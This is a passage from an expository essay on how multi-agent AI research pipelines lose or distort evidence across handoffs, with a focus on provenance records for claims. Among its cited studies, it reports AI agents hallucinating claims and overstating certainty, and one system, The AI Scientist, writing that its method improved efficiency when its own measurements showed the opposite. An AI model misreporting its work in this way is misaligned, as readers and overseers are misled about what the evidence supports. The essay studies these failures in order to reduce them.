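Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Newspaper-style rewriting changed up to 75%. The medical rates were lower, from 13% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although one lowered it more often in medical text and two showed no clear tendency on scientific findings. Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest GPT model did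 no better than the smallest.

Longer texts are closer to what a subagent summarizes. In tests that included summarizing whole academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because they haven't fully validated the evaluation of longer texts against human judgments.

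Even for single sentences, people often disagree about which version sounds more certain. Agreement among 129 human raters was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judging model matched the raters' consensus better than the average rater did, but many of the changes it detected must be subtle. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number, since random disagreement would not favour increases over decreases.

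Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty lowered distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. It also made increases and decreases about equally common. That removes the average bias, but opposite errors in different sentences don't cancel out for a reader who relies on only one of them. Weakening a claim can also do harm. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes handoffs that turn a firm restriction into a caveat.

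### When each version starts from the last

A research pipeline may rewrite a finding several times, as a note, a merged summary, a draft and an edited report. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output for five rounds. With scientific findings, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round. With radiology text, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific findings. The researchers suggest that this left more for later rounds to remove, but they didn't test it.

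An earlier study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), tested much longer chains by having models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load destroyed a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. Texts lost facts more slowly through French, German and Dutch than through Thai, and they also lost facts when models repeatedly rephrased them in English. In chains with two models and four intermediate languages, about 5% of the statements still matched the original by the tenth round.

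The study used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and few pipelines translate findings, so it is better evidence that small changes can accumulate than of how much a current pipeline loses. Its remedies also don't fully carry over to preserving a finding's certainty. Mohamed and colleagues preserved more facts by making the models' word choice less random, but Belem and colleagues found that removing this randomness distorted certainty more.

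More capable models also damage text that they edit repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They gave each model an edit and then its inverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again, so a perfect model would return the original document. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content, but 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss. In a longer test of four GPT models, the damage was still growing after 100 edits, though more slowly.

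Most of the loss came in a few large drops, although the averages make the decline look steady. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Altered entries are harder for a checker to catch, because counting the entries won't reveal them.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little checking between steps and points out that working products can reduce the damage with verification loops. Models are also improving quickly, and the GPT series' final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The result applies more directly to pipelines whose agents keep revising one shared draft than to summaries, which are supposed to leave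 things out, so 25% is not an estimate of what a summary loses.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, distinguished what is lost in a single summary from what is lost when summaries are themselves summarized. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules, each simple enough for a designer to explain in 300 characters. One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent passed the next a note of at most 300 characters.

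All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached in about four rounds. Agents that received the complete record of earlier rounds did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. When Liu kept the 300-character limit but let each writer consult the complete record before writing, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Asking writers to include evidence, revise the previous note or keep a structured list of what they knew made little difference.

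A research pipeline differs from a game, but it can lose conflicting evidence in the same way. Two stroke trials might disagree because one enrolled older patients. An agent can discover this only if it sees both results with the patients' ages, and a summary written before the second trial was read may have left out the ages from the first. Writing each new summary from the saved documents would avoid that loss, but not the distortion that Belem and colleagues found in the first rewrite, when the model was given the original sentence.

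### Confidence laundering: passing on a decision without the doubt

So far, the doubt has been about the source, but an agent may also be unsure of its own work, such as whether it picked the right figure from a table. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in five steps that handoffs hide this kind of doubt.

1. Before an agent commits to an output, it may be torn between several possibilities.
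2. The next agent or tool needs one definite thing to work with, such as a search query, a figure or an answer, so the first agent has to choose.
3. A confident choice and a near tie can produce exactly the same output, and the receiver can't tell them apart.
4. The receiver doesn't just read the output. It uses it as a premise for further reasoning or action.
5. A complete, well-formed output looks reliable, so the receiver trusts it more than the first agent had grounds to.

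Confidence in a finding can increase as the finding passes through a pipeline, even if no evidence is added. The researchers call this confidence laundering.

The third step is sound for a bare number or a search query. If a subagent returns only "12%", nothing shows whether it was unsure between 12% and 21%. The step is weaker for written notes, which have room for "the table is unclear; possibly 21%". The loss then depends on what the agent writes and what the receiver keeps, and better instructions might reduce it. The fifth step is an empirical claim, supported by a test by Shi and colleagues in which every receiving model was less overconfident when it got a signal of the sender's uncertainty. A receiver can also check an output itself, but it then has to find the reason for doubt again.

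They propose passing on part of the first model's internal state, which they call latent uncertainty. The receiving model could get a risk score computed from that state, a few numerical vectors added to its input, or some of the internal activations. In an experiment with a small Qwen model, they asked each question several times and treated widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. The internal state predicted this uncertainty better than the answer alone, a confidence score, or a written statement of doubt.

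This shows that the words leave out information the model holds, but not that passing on that information would make a research report more accurate. A model can give the same wrong answer every time. The method also needs access to the model's internals and compatible models at both ends. Many pipelines use commercial models that don't offer this access, and a person inspecting the handoff couldn't read the vectors.

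A confidence score is simpler, but it helps only if it is accurate, and a bad score can be worse than none. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that an untrained model's stated confidence had a Brier score above 0.34 on logic and mathematics. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. In a system that had learned to use confidence scores, corrupting them made the receiving agent less accurate. When the scores were marked as unavailable, the agent judged the content instead and kept its accuracy.

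When the doubt comes from the source, copying the source's wording is easier and more direct. A subagent could return the trial report's sentence with the age limit and the interval, and a program could confirm that the copy is exact. Even if an agent has complete confidence in its reading of "12%", neither that confidence nor its internal state would convey that the interval runs from 1% to 22%.

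It matters which sentence the subagent quotes, however. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, although the study covered one model and a small set of journals. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that models may interpret general statements, such as "the drug reduces strokes", more broadly than scientists intend. Even with an exact quotation, the subagent would therefore need to add the patients' ages if the quoted sentence omitted them.

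Quoting one source also does not preserve its conflict with another. The sceptical pass can be used to reduce this loss as well as measure it. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the extracts from both passes and had them revise their reports without further searching. Scores on a separate, expert-written test of report quality rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. When the models received the full cited documents instead, their scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. The extracts contained about a tenth as much text as the documents for Luna and a fifth as much for Sonnet 5, but producing them had required a model to go through every cited document twice for each claim.

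## When a summary can stand in for its source

A lead agent that receives a note can rely on it or open the source. The choice depends partly on how serious an error would be and partly on how likely the note is to be wrong. That likelihood varies with the model that wrote the note, the number of documents it summarizes and the kind of claim it contains.

### From the note to the article, and from the article to the trial

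Suppose the subagent in the stroke example read a news article about the trial instead of the trial report, and noted that the drug "cuts strokes by 12%". The lead agent can check the note against the source document, here the article, to see whether the subagent misread it. It can also check the article against the primary source, the trial report, to see whether the journalist misread that. If the article left out the age limit, the note will still match the article, so the first check won't reveal the omission.

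News reports of trials are a hard case because they usually get the main result right but leave out its limits. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* (Heston, 2024) compared 50 randomized trials from leading medical journals with a news report on each. The conclusions agreed in 43 cases (86%), but only 19 reports gave a p-value or confidence interval and only 14 mentioned the study's limitations. All seven mismatches overstated the result. One report applied a finding about a single age group to all ages. Another had a headline stating that a supplement reduced cardiovascular events, when the trial concluded only that it "might". An agent could summarize either report faithfully and still pass on the error.

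Reaching the primary source may not help if the agent reads only the abstract. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) checked the abstracts, press releases and news items for 41 trials for "spin", meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. They found it in 17 abstracts, and for 16 of those the press release and the news items repeated it. Only three of the other 24 trials had press releases that introduced spin. An agent that follows a news article back to an abstract may therefore find the same overstatement there, so it needs to read the results themselves.

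Journal articles can be second-hand too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the works they cited. About 16.9% of the references were wrong in some way, and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the cited work, though the rates varied widely between studies. In 5.3% of cases, the cited work was only repeating someone else's finding. If a subagent's source is a review article that mentions the stroke trial, the lead agent still has reason to look for the trial report. The second step is unnecessary only when the claim is about the source document itself, such as what a newspaper reported on a certain day.

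### Which agents make the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues measured how often agents in different roles go wrong. They tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions with a public leaderboard. Their test takes one sentence that an agent wrote and everything the agent had received. A judging model, GPT-5 mini, then works through four steps:

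1. It copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

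The test for extracts is simpler. The judge checks whether the full page supports the extract, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

The table shows the share of samples with a mistake. A dash means Hirsch and colleagues did not test that kind of output in that system.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
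| Summary of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Search engine's answer from several documents | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft by a separate reporter agent | – | 61.6% | – |
| Lead agent's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Extracts and summaries of one document had mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of samples, while researchers' notes, which draw on several documents, had mistakes in 46.6% to 70.8%. Differences between models don't explain this gap. TrajectoryKit used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for both jobs, and MS-Agent used a stronger model for the notes (GPT-5 mini) than for the page summaries (GPT-5 nano).

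A statement can be true and still count as a mistake in this table. One AI-Q report stated that Berkshire Hathaway expected in 1992 to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price. The researcher had written the same in its note and linked to the company's shareholder letter, but the lead agent dropped the link, so the sentence counted as a mistake. Missing citations account for only a minority of the researchers' mistakes. Hallucinations made up 79% of these mistakes in AI-Q (56% of all sampled sentences) and 92% in MS-Agent (43% of all sampled sentences). A sentence counts as a hallucination even if only part of it lacks support.

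Each role in the table has only 110 to 200 samples, drawn from 20 questions with at most ten samples per agent for each question. The 0.9% error rate is one mistake in 110 summaries, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

The judge also makes mistakes. Pairs of graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports, with a third person settling disagreements, and the judge chose the same label for 76% of them. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.62 against the settled labels, while the students scored 0.71 with each other before settling disagreements. The lead agent wrote these sentences, so nobody has validated the high rates for researchers' notes in the same way. When given several long documents, the judge may sometimes miss a supporting passage and wrongly report a hallucination.

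Hirsch and colleagues looked for where the errors in a finished report began by working backwards from each sentence that its cited sources didn't support. They tested the lead agent first. If the sentence failed, they attributed the error to the lead agent and stopped. If it passed, they followed the supporting passages to the agents that had written them and tested those agents, continuing until an agent failed or they reached a source document.

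In one AI-Q run, the search engine's answer introduced the claim that the US Space Force planned to share tracking data with other users. None of the retrieved pages mentioned such plans. The researcher repeated the claim accurately and attached links to real articles, and the lead agent passed on both unchanged.

Such cases were a minority. The lead agent was the origin of 84.7% of the traced errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, about 70% of the lead agent's errors concerned citations and the rest were hallucinations. AI-Q's researchers had the worst record in that system, but only 14.8% of the errors in its reports were traced to them, partly because the lead agent leaves out much of what they write. The tracing also stops at the first failure, so if the lead agent drops a citation from a claim that a researcher invented, the error is attributed only to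 the lead agent. The 84.7% is therefore weak evidence that researchers' notes are safe to rely on.

The researchers then changed AI-Q and ran it on 50 questions. In one version, they gave the lead agent extracts from the pages a researcher agent had cited instead of that agent's notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with almost no change in the overall quality score. In another version, they added one sentence instructing the lead agent not to use information without citations, and recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%.

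The 5.2-point gain in recall is uncertain. The standard errors are 3.9 points for the original system and 4.1 for the version with extracts. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 5.7 points, which is larger than the gain. The 6.5-point gain in precision is better supported, with a standard error of about 3.6. Both versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more conclusive, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report one.

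### When nothing in the summary is false

The test examines only what an agent wrote, so it can't detect what the agent left out. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of omissions using about 600 company documents, half quarterly filings and half transcripts of earnings calls. One model shortened each document to 4–5% of its length. Another read the original or the summary and judged whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad.

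The reading model's judgment changed for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls when it read a summary instead of the original. Some of this was the model's own inconsistency, since rereading the original changed its judgment for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to the filing summaries that had changed the judgment, the original judgment returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

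A summary of one document is fairly good evidence that the document contains a particular statement, but much weaker evidence of what the document as a whole implies. This weakness may contribute to the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found in finished reports.

A lead agent can't count on noticing a bad summary either. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked 14 models to summarize documents with the help of a subagent that returned five sentences on each document and no source text. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, in a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they changed attention to convolution. On average, the models repeated the false claims in 40.1% of cases, and more often for papers published after their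 training. When the models answered questions about long documents from a subagent's report, the rate was 94.7%. Telling the models to verify what the subagent returned reduced the problem, but an agent without the source can check a claim only against what it already knows.

### Conditions for opening the source

A wrong summary can be as well written as a correct one, so whether to rely on a summary must depend on how it was produced and what it will support. A summary can usually stand in for its source if a capable model wrote it from a single document, it names that document, and the claim is a plain statement that no other source disputes. The table lists the conditions that call for opening the source.

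| Condition | What to open | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The note combines several documents | The passage behind each part of the claim | Data from three pipelines |
| The claim contains an exact figure or a quotation | The table or sentence, with its labels and units | Mixed data on figures, reasoning on quotations |
| The claim is causal or superlative | The primary source's methods and results, and for superlatives other sources too | Data on causal claims, reasoning on superlatives |
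| The claim has no citation | The source, if an agent can find it again | Reasoning |
| A weak model wrote the note | The source document | Controlled experiments with older models |
| Sources conflict, or may conflict | Both documents | Data from planted conflicts |

The evidence on exact figures comes mainly from agents that run experiments and write papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 such papers against the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. Likewise, finding "12%" in the trial report proves little if it is the share of patients who dropped out, so the lead agent has to read the words around the number.

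*ScientistCrew* (2026) found far fewer wrong figures. People checked 618 numbers in five papers by AI systems and found one error, though one or two sentences in each paper claimed more than the study had tested. Five papers are too few to establish an error rate, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew these five from a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 papers had passed an integrity check. The risk evidently depends on the system. Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly found precise statistics in TrajectoryKit's reports that the cited sources didn't contain. A paraphrase inside quotation marks is an error even if it keeps the meaning, because readers expect the exact words.

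Causal claims often go wrong before any agent reads them. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* cites an analysis by Sumner and colleagues in which 39% of news reports and a third of press releases presented an association as a cause. Models can exaggerate further. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneralized conclusion, though the confidence interval ran from an 11% increase to more than a tripling. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion by giving newer models more specific instructions, so the wording or the model may matter. Even when a prompt asks for accuracy, the lead agent still needs to check whether the study was an experiment or only observed a pattern.

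Superlatives raise a different problem. If a note calls the drug "the first to prevent strokes in people over 75", a single earlier drug that did so would disprove the claim, but the source is unlikely to mention that drug. Reading the source can therefore confirm only that its author believed the claim.

Without a citation, the lead agent can't tell whether a statement came from one document, five, or none, so it can't check any of the other conditions. The statement may still be true, and the lead agent can either send a subagent to find the source again or leave the claim out.

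In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the model that condensed patients' records and the size of the model that answered questions from the condensed text. Enlarging the condensing model from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. A powerful lead agent therefore can't make up for a poor subagent. Among failures caused by the condensed text, the text gave a wrong answer in 36.3% and omitted some or all of the necessary information in the rest.

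But the same study also limits this condition. In a simplified research pipeline, subagents with as few as 3 billion parameters kept 99% of a leading model's accuracy at 26% of the cost, though the models tested are now old. "Weak" also has to mean weak at the particular task. GPT-5 nano is a small model, but its page summaries had the lowest mistake rate in Hirsch and colleagues' study.

When sources conflict, a lead agent is least likely to have any sign that it should check them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicts in the files for 11 legal reviews of companies by changing a number in some documents but not others. When subagents did all the reading, they retrieved both numbers in 68.7% of cases but reported both in only 35.2% of those cases. A subagent has no reason to mention a number that looks unremarkable in the document where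 it appears.

The system flagged conflicts between two numbers more often when one subagent had read both. In those cases, the final report flagged the conflict 34.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a single agent working alone on the same cases. When different subagents had read the numbers, the system flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. It is therefore best for one agent to read both figures for the same quantity, with both documents open.

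### Does rereading cancel the benefit of delegation?

Delegation saves the lead agent from reading everything. One objection to having it open the sources is that it might as well have read them in the first place.

Cost is a sound objection to verifying every claim in depth. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that searches for documents about a claim, summarizes them, and then goes back to each document for details that its summary omitted. It correctly judged 83.4% of claims from research reports, compared with 58.5% for the best checker that read only search snippets. But it cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232, far more than the $1 to $3 that Google estimates for a typical research task. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

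Most of that money pays for finding and reading new documents. A lead agent that only needs to confirm a note can open the passage the note relies on, if the note identifies it. Suppose ten subagents read 500,000 tokens in total, and the lead agent selects 40 claims that meet one of the conditions. Reading 500 tokens around each passage would take 20,000 tokens, or 4% of what the subagents read. Replacing AI-Q's notes with extracts works on the same principle, since subagents still do the searching and the lead agent sees the relevant source text.

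Targeted checks can't recover everything. Lee and colleagues tested an agent that compared summaries by two models, searched the original for the points where they differed, read short passages and chose the better-supported summary. The share of changed judgments fell from 31.5% to 19.5% for filings, and to 19.9% for calls. Most of the improvement for filings came from telling the models to keep caveats and comparisons, which alone had lowered the share to 21.2%. When choosing between the same pairs of summaries, checking passages beat random choice by only 2.0 points for filings and 3.7 for calls. A passage can confirm a figure and its labels, but a caveat may be many pages away. For a claim about what a whole document implies, the lead agent has to read more of it, or at least the sections on methods and limitations.

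Zhang and colleagues tested the objection most directly by giving every arrangement about the same budget. Single agents found 16.2% of the planted conflicts, systems in which only subagents could open documents found 13.2%, and systems in which the lead agent could both delegate and read documents found 24.2%. Two of the three models made little use of their subagents when they had the choice, so their results are weak evidence about combining delegation with direct reading. The third, Claude Haiku 5.5, delegated in every run. It found 15.8% of the conflicts alone, 17.8% when subagents did all the reading, and 30.1% when it could also open the documents itself.

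## Provenance: the record that should travel with a claim

A lead agent deciding whether to open a source needs the claim's provenance, meaning its origin and what agents did to it. Two kinds of record can supply this. A record of process lists which agent ran which tool, when, and what the tool returned. A record of evidence links each claim to the passages that support or contradict it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, treats the two as different views of the same run. Neither can replace the other. A record of evidence doesn't show how agents worked, because they can reach the same supporting passages in different ways. Material can also influence a result without supporting it, as when a false note in an agent's memory leads it to act without justifying the action, so a record of process isn't enough to show that a claim is supported.

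A log of the stroke research might show that a subagent searched for the drug at 10:02, opened the trial report at 10:03 and returned a note at 10:05, and that the lead agent wrote "cuts strokes by 12%" at 10:20. The log could be accurate and complete, and the lead agent's claim would still be unsupported, because the trial covered only patients over 75.

Something similar happened with The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that, when given the task of making neural network training more energy-efficient, the system produced a method that raised accuracy but used 23% more computing operations and took 18% longer. Its paper still claimed improved training efficiency. The logs showed which code had run and what it had measured, but not which measurement was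 supposed to support the claim. Independent evaluators found the contradiction, but only after hours of reading code and logs. They would have found it much faster if the paper had linked "improved efficiency" to a set of accuracy figures, because the mismatch would have been visible.

### Recording the process

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes how a piece of data came about using three basic elements. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is whatever is responsible for the activity, such as a person or a piece of software. Named relations such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasAttributedTo" connect them. In the stroke example, the trial report and the subagent's note are entities, reading is the activity that used the report and generated the note, and the subagent is the agent. A reader can follow the links from the note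 back to the report or forward to every draft that used the note.

The standard has no specific terms for prompts or language model calls, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as one type of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, whose provider and settings are recorded, and generates a response. If a tool relied on a model's response, a "wasInformedBy" link joins the tool run to the model call.

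The resulting graph can answer four questions:

- What input led an agent to a decision?
- How did the decision change the rest of the work?
- Which later outputs did it affect?
- Where did wrong data originate, and through which agents did it spread?

Software captures all this during the run, so the agent doesn't have to describe its own actions. A programmer adds a short marker to each tool's code and wraps the model in a recording layer.

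Souza and colleagues applied the extension to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an agent chooses settings for the next one, using scores from a physics simulation and its own earlier decisions. One bad choice can therefore affect many later layers, and researchers can use the graph to trace it back to the prompt and scores behind it. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The evaluation shows that the graph makes this kind of tracing possible, but it doesn't measure whether the tracing improves the agent's decisions.

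For a research report, a record at this level can show that the lead agent's prompt contained twenty notes and that its response contained the sentence "cuts strokes by 12%". It doesn't show which of the notes, if any, support that sentence.

### Recording the evidence

To close this gap, Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph with a separate entry for every claim. A source entry holds an address, an excerpt and a time. A reasoning entry holds an inference, its type and the model that made it. A claim entry holds the statement and its place in the report. The links between entries have labels such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a strength from 0 to 1.

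They define four measures on this graph. *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough, so it is close to citation precision. *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim using the graph and the sources.

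Suppose a report's only claim was "cuts strokes by 12%", with a complete path to the trial report. Its coverage would be 100% and its soundness 0%. If a subagent had also found the second trial, which showed no clear reduction, and the report left it out, contradiction transparency would be 0% too. But if no subagent had found the second trial, the measure would not reflect the omission, because it counts only conflicts among sources the system retrieved.

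A link at the end of a sentence shows only that a citation is present. The linked page may be relevant without supporting the claim, or may even contradict it. Rasheed and colleagues trace part of the problem to similarity search. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds pages that mention both X and Y, whether or not they conclude that the treatment works. Rasheed and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the architecture, but it applies to the search step, and an agent that reads the page can still notice that its conclusion is negative.

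Wang and colleagues add a useful category, the candidate link, for cases where content passed from a document into a claim but the record doesn't state whether the document supports the claim. Most citations in an unchecked report would fall into this category.

Some pipelines already require each fact to be linked to its source. In the system described in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026), a note that draws on more than one page must mark each fact with the number of its source. The writer agent in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) delivers a map from claims to sources along with its paper. The paper's numbers must trace back to the experiments' outputs, and the agent may use the summary in its memory only to guide interpretation.

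AI-Q, the NVIDIA pipeline, has a looser arrangement. According to the instructions that Hirsch and colleagues gave their human raters, the lead agent works from a plan that usually has no citations, a list of verified addresses, and several one-page notes, each with its own reference numbering. Reference 3 in one note may therefore be a different page from reference 3 in another, and the lead agent has to renumber them when merging the notes. This may be one reason most of its errors concerned citations. If identifiers stayed the same throughout a run, the lead agent would not have to renumber them.

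### A record for the drug-trial claim

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AutoPaper, a writing system that attaches a record to every candidate sentence. The record includes the route to the source, the citation's status, whether the evidence supports the sentence, how strongly the sentence is hedged, the version of the checking program, and what revision should follow. The table shows a similar record, with invented entries, for the sentence about the stroke drug.

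| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The drug cuts strokes by 12%" (section 2 of the report) | Which sentence must change if the evidence changes? |
| Exact passage | "In patients over 75, strokes fell by 12% (95% CI 1% to 22%)" | Does the source support the claim? |
| Address | Link to the trial report; results, second paragraph | What does the surrounding text add? |
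| Retrieval date | 2 December 2026, with a saved copy | Has the page changed since then? |
| Agents | Subagent 3 read the page and the lead agent wrote the sentence; model versions | What else needs checking if one of them proves unreliable? |
| Transformation | Subagent 3 paraphrased the passage as "cuts strokes by 12% in older patients"; the lead agent shortened this | Where did the age limit and the interval disappear? |
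| Evidence against | Subagent 5's note on a second trial | Did the agents find a conflict that the report omits? |
| Checks | Address opens: passed. Passage matches saved copy: passed. Passage supports claim: not run. | What remains to be checked? |

The exact passage is the most useful field for catching the error, because anyone who compares it with the claim can see that the age limit is missing, without opening the trial report. The transformation field then shows at which handoff each qualification disappeared.

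The other fields matter more when something changes later. If the journal retracts the trial, a search by address finds every sentence that relies on it. If two notes list the same address, a lead agent can avoid counting them as two separate findings. The last field has to list the checks nobody ran as well as those the claim passed, or a reader may assume two passes mean the claim is sound.

Software can fill in the address, date, agents and saved copy. It can also store the text before and after each handoff, which is safer than asking an agent to describe what it changed. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim and identifying evidence against the claim both require judgment.

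Such a record might take 250 tokens, so a report with 200 claims would need 50,000 tokens of records, two and a half times the combined length of ten subagents' 2,000-token summaries. It would be more practical to store the records in a file and give each claim an identifier for its record. The most important claims could still include the passage itself, so that the lead agent sees it without looking it up.

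### Tests of whether the records help

The best evidence comes from *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026), which presents a writing system, ClaimWriter, and an audit method, ClaimProbe. ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline derived from the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that keep their links to the sources. ClaimProbe splits a finished report into claims and compares them with the retrieved evidence. It measures hallucination, claims attributed to the wrong source, the state of the citations, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes.

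Wu took three existing research pipelines and replaced only the agent that writes the report, using ClaimWriter instead. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. The share of necessary facts in the reports rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, so ClaimWriter did not make fewer errors just by saying less. Overall quality stayed much the same.

Because the searching and reading stayed the same, the gain must come from the writing stage. The links alone may not have produced it, since ClaimWriter also extracts facts in a separate step and organizes them differently. ClaimProbe and ClaimWriter both work claim by claim, which could favour ClaimWriter in the scoring.

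The results for *YouRA* (2026), a research agent designed to keep its evidence traceable, are mixed. Two automated analyses agreed that 27 of its 30 papers used real data, compared with 17 of 30 for AI Scientist V2 and 11 of 30 for MLR-Agent. But an automated detector flagged about as many hallucinations in YouRA's papers as in AI Scientist V2's. After people checked a sample and the researchers adjusted for false alarms, the estimates were 317 hallucinations for YouRA, 298 for AI Scientist V2 and 429 for MLR-Agent. The three systems differ in many ways, so neither result isolates the effect of keeping records, but a traceable system can evidently still produce many unsupported statements.

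Claims can also be linked to their evidence after an answer is written. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) split finished answers into single claims, searched a document collection for evidence on each, and flagged the claims that lacked it. It checked numbers more strictly, comparing value, unit and scale. In a financial system with eight specialized agents, 87.4% of 23,093 claims had support. For general questions checked against Wikipedia, 69.6% of 3,082 claims did.

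We can infer little from the difference about how accurate the two sets of answers were. In the Wikipedia test, the search put a supporting passage among its top five results only 72.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% in finance, so some claims probably failed because the search missed the evidence for them. In finance, the evidence consisted of the agents' own data and logs. If a subagent had misread 12% as 21% and the log contained the misreading, "21%" would have counted as supported. Saxena and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, with a language model as judge and no comparison with other methods. It shows that a program can link large numbers of claims to evidence, but not that readers or agents make fewer mistakes as a result.

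Better tests would need better benchmarks. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. Wang and colleagues found none in their catalogue that covers a complete provenance chain.

### Rebuilding a record from raw logs

Many pipelines keep only a chronological log. The order of entries doesn't show which steps depend on which, because a step may use a file from much earlier and neighbouring entries may be unrelated. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs these dependencies after the run.

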